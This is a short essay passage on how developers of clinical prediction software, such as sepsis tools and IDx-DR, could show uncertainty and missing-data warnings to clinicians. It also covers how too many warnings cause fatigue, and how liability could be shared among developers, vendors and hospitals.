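Developers know things about a program that hospitals can't easily discover. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma suggest how developers could build some of this knowledge into what clinicians see. A program could show how uncertain a prediction is, warn when a patient's record lacks data the program needs, and mark a "scope boundary" where a decision also depends on something only the patient can supply. It could also prompt the doctor to justify her own view.

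Such notices would have helped in some of the cases. A sepsis program could display a notice that no blood count was available yet, or that a standard dose of fluid may be unsafe for someone on dialysis. IDx-DR could display a notice that a photograph had only just passed its quality check, and show the program's accuracy on pictures of that quality if its makers have measured it.

A system can give too many warnings. Starke and colleagues accept that an overcautious output can mislead when the evidence is very strong. If every result carries the same warning, clinicians will soon stop reading it, and it will protect the developer more than the patient. A useful warning appears only when something about the case is unusual, and it specifies what the clinician should check.

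Developers should also accept some liability when a program fails within the conditions they specified, as the manufacturer of IDx-DR does. Mussie would divide responsibility among developers, vendors and hospitals according to their influence on the decision. None of them can foresee every unusual patient, so a nurse on a night shift also needs the phone number of someone with authority to override the output.
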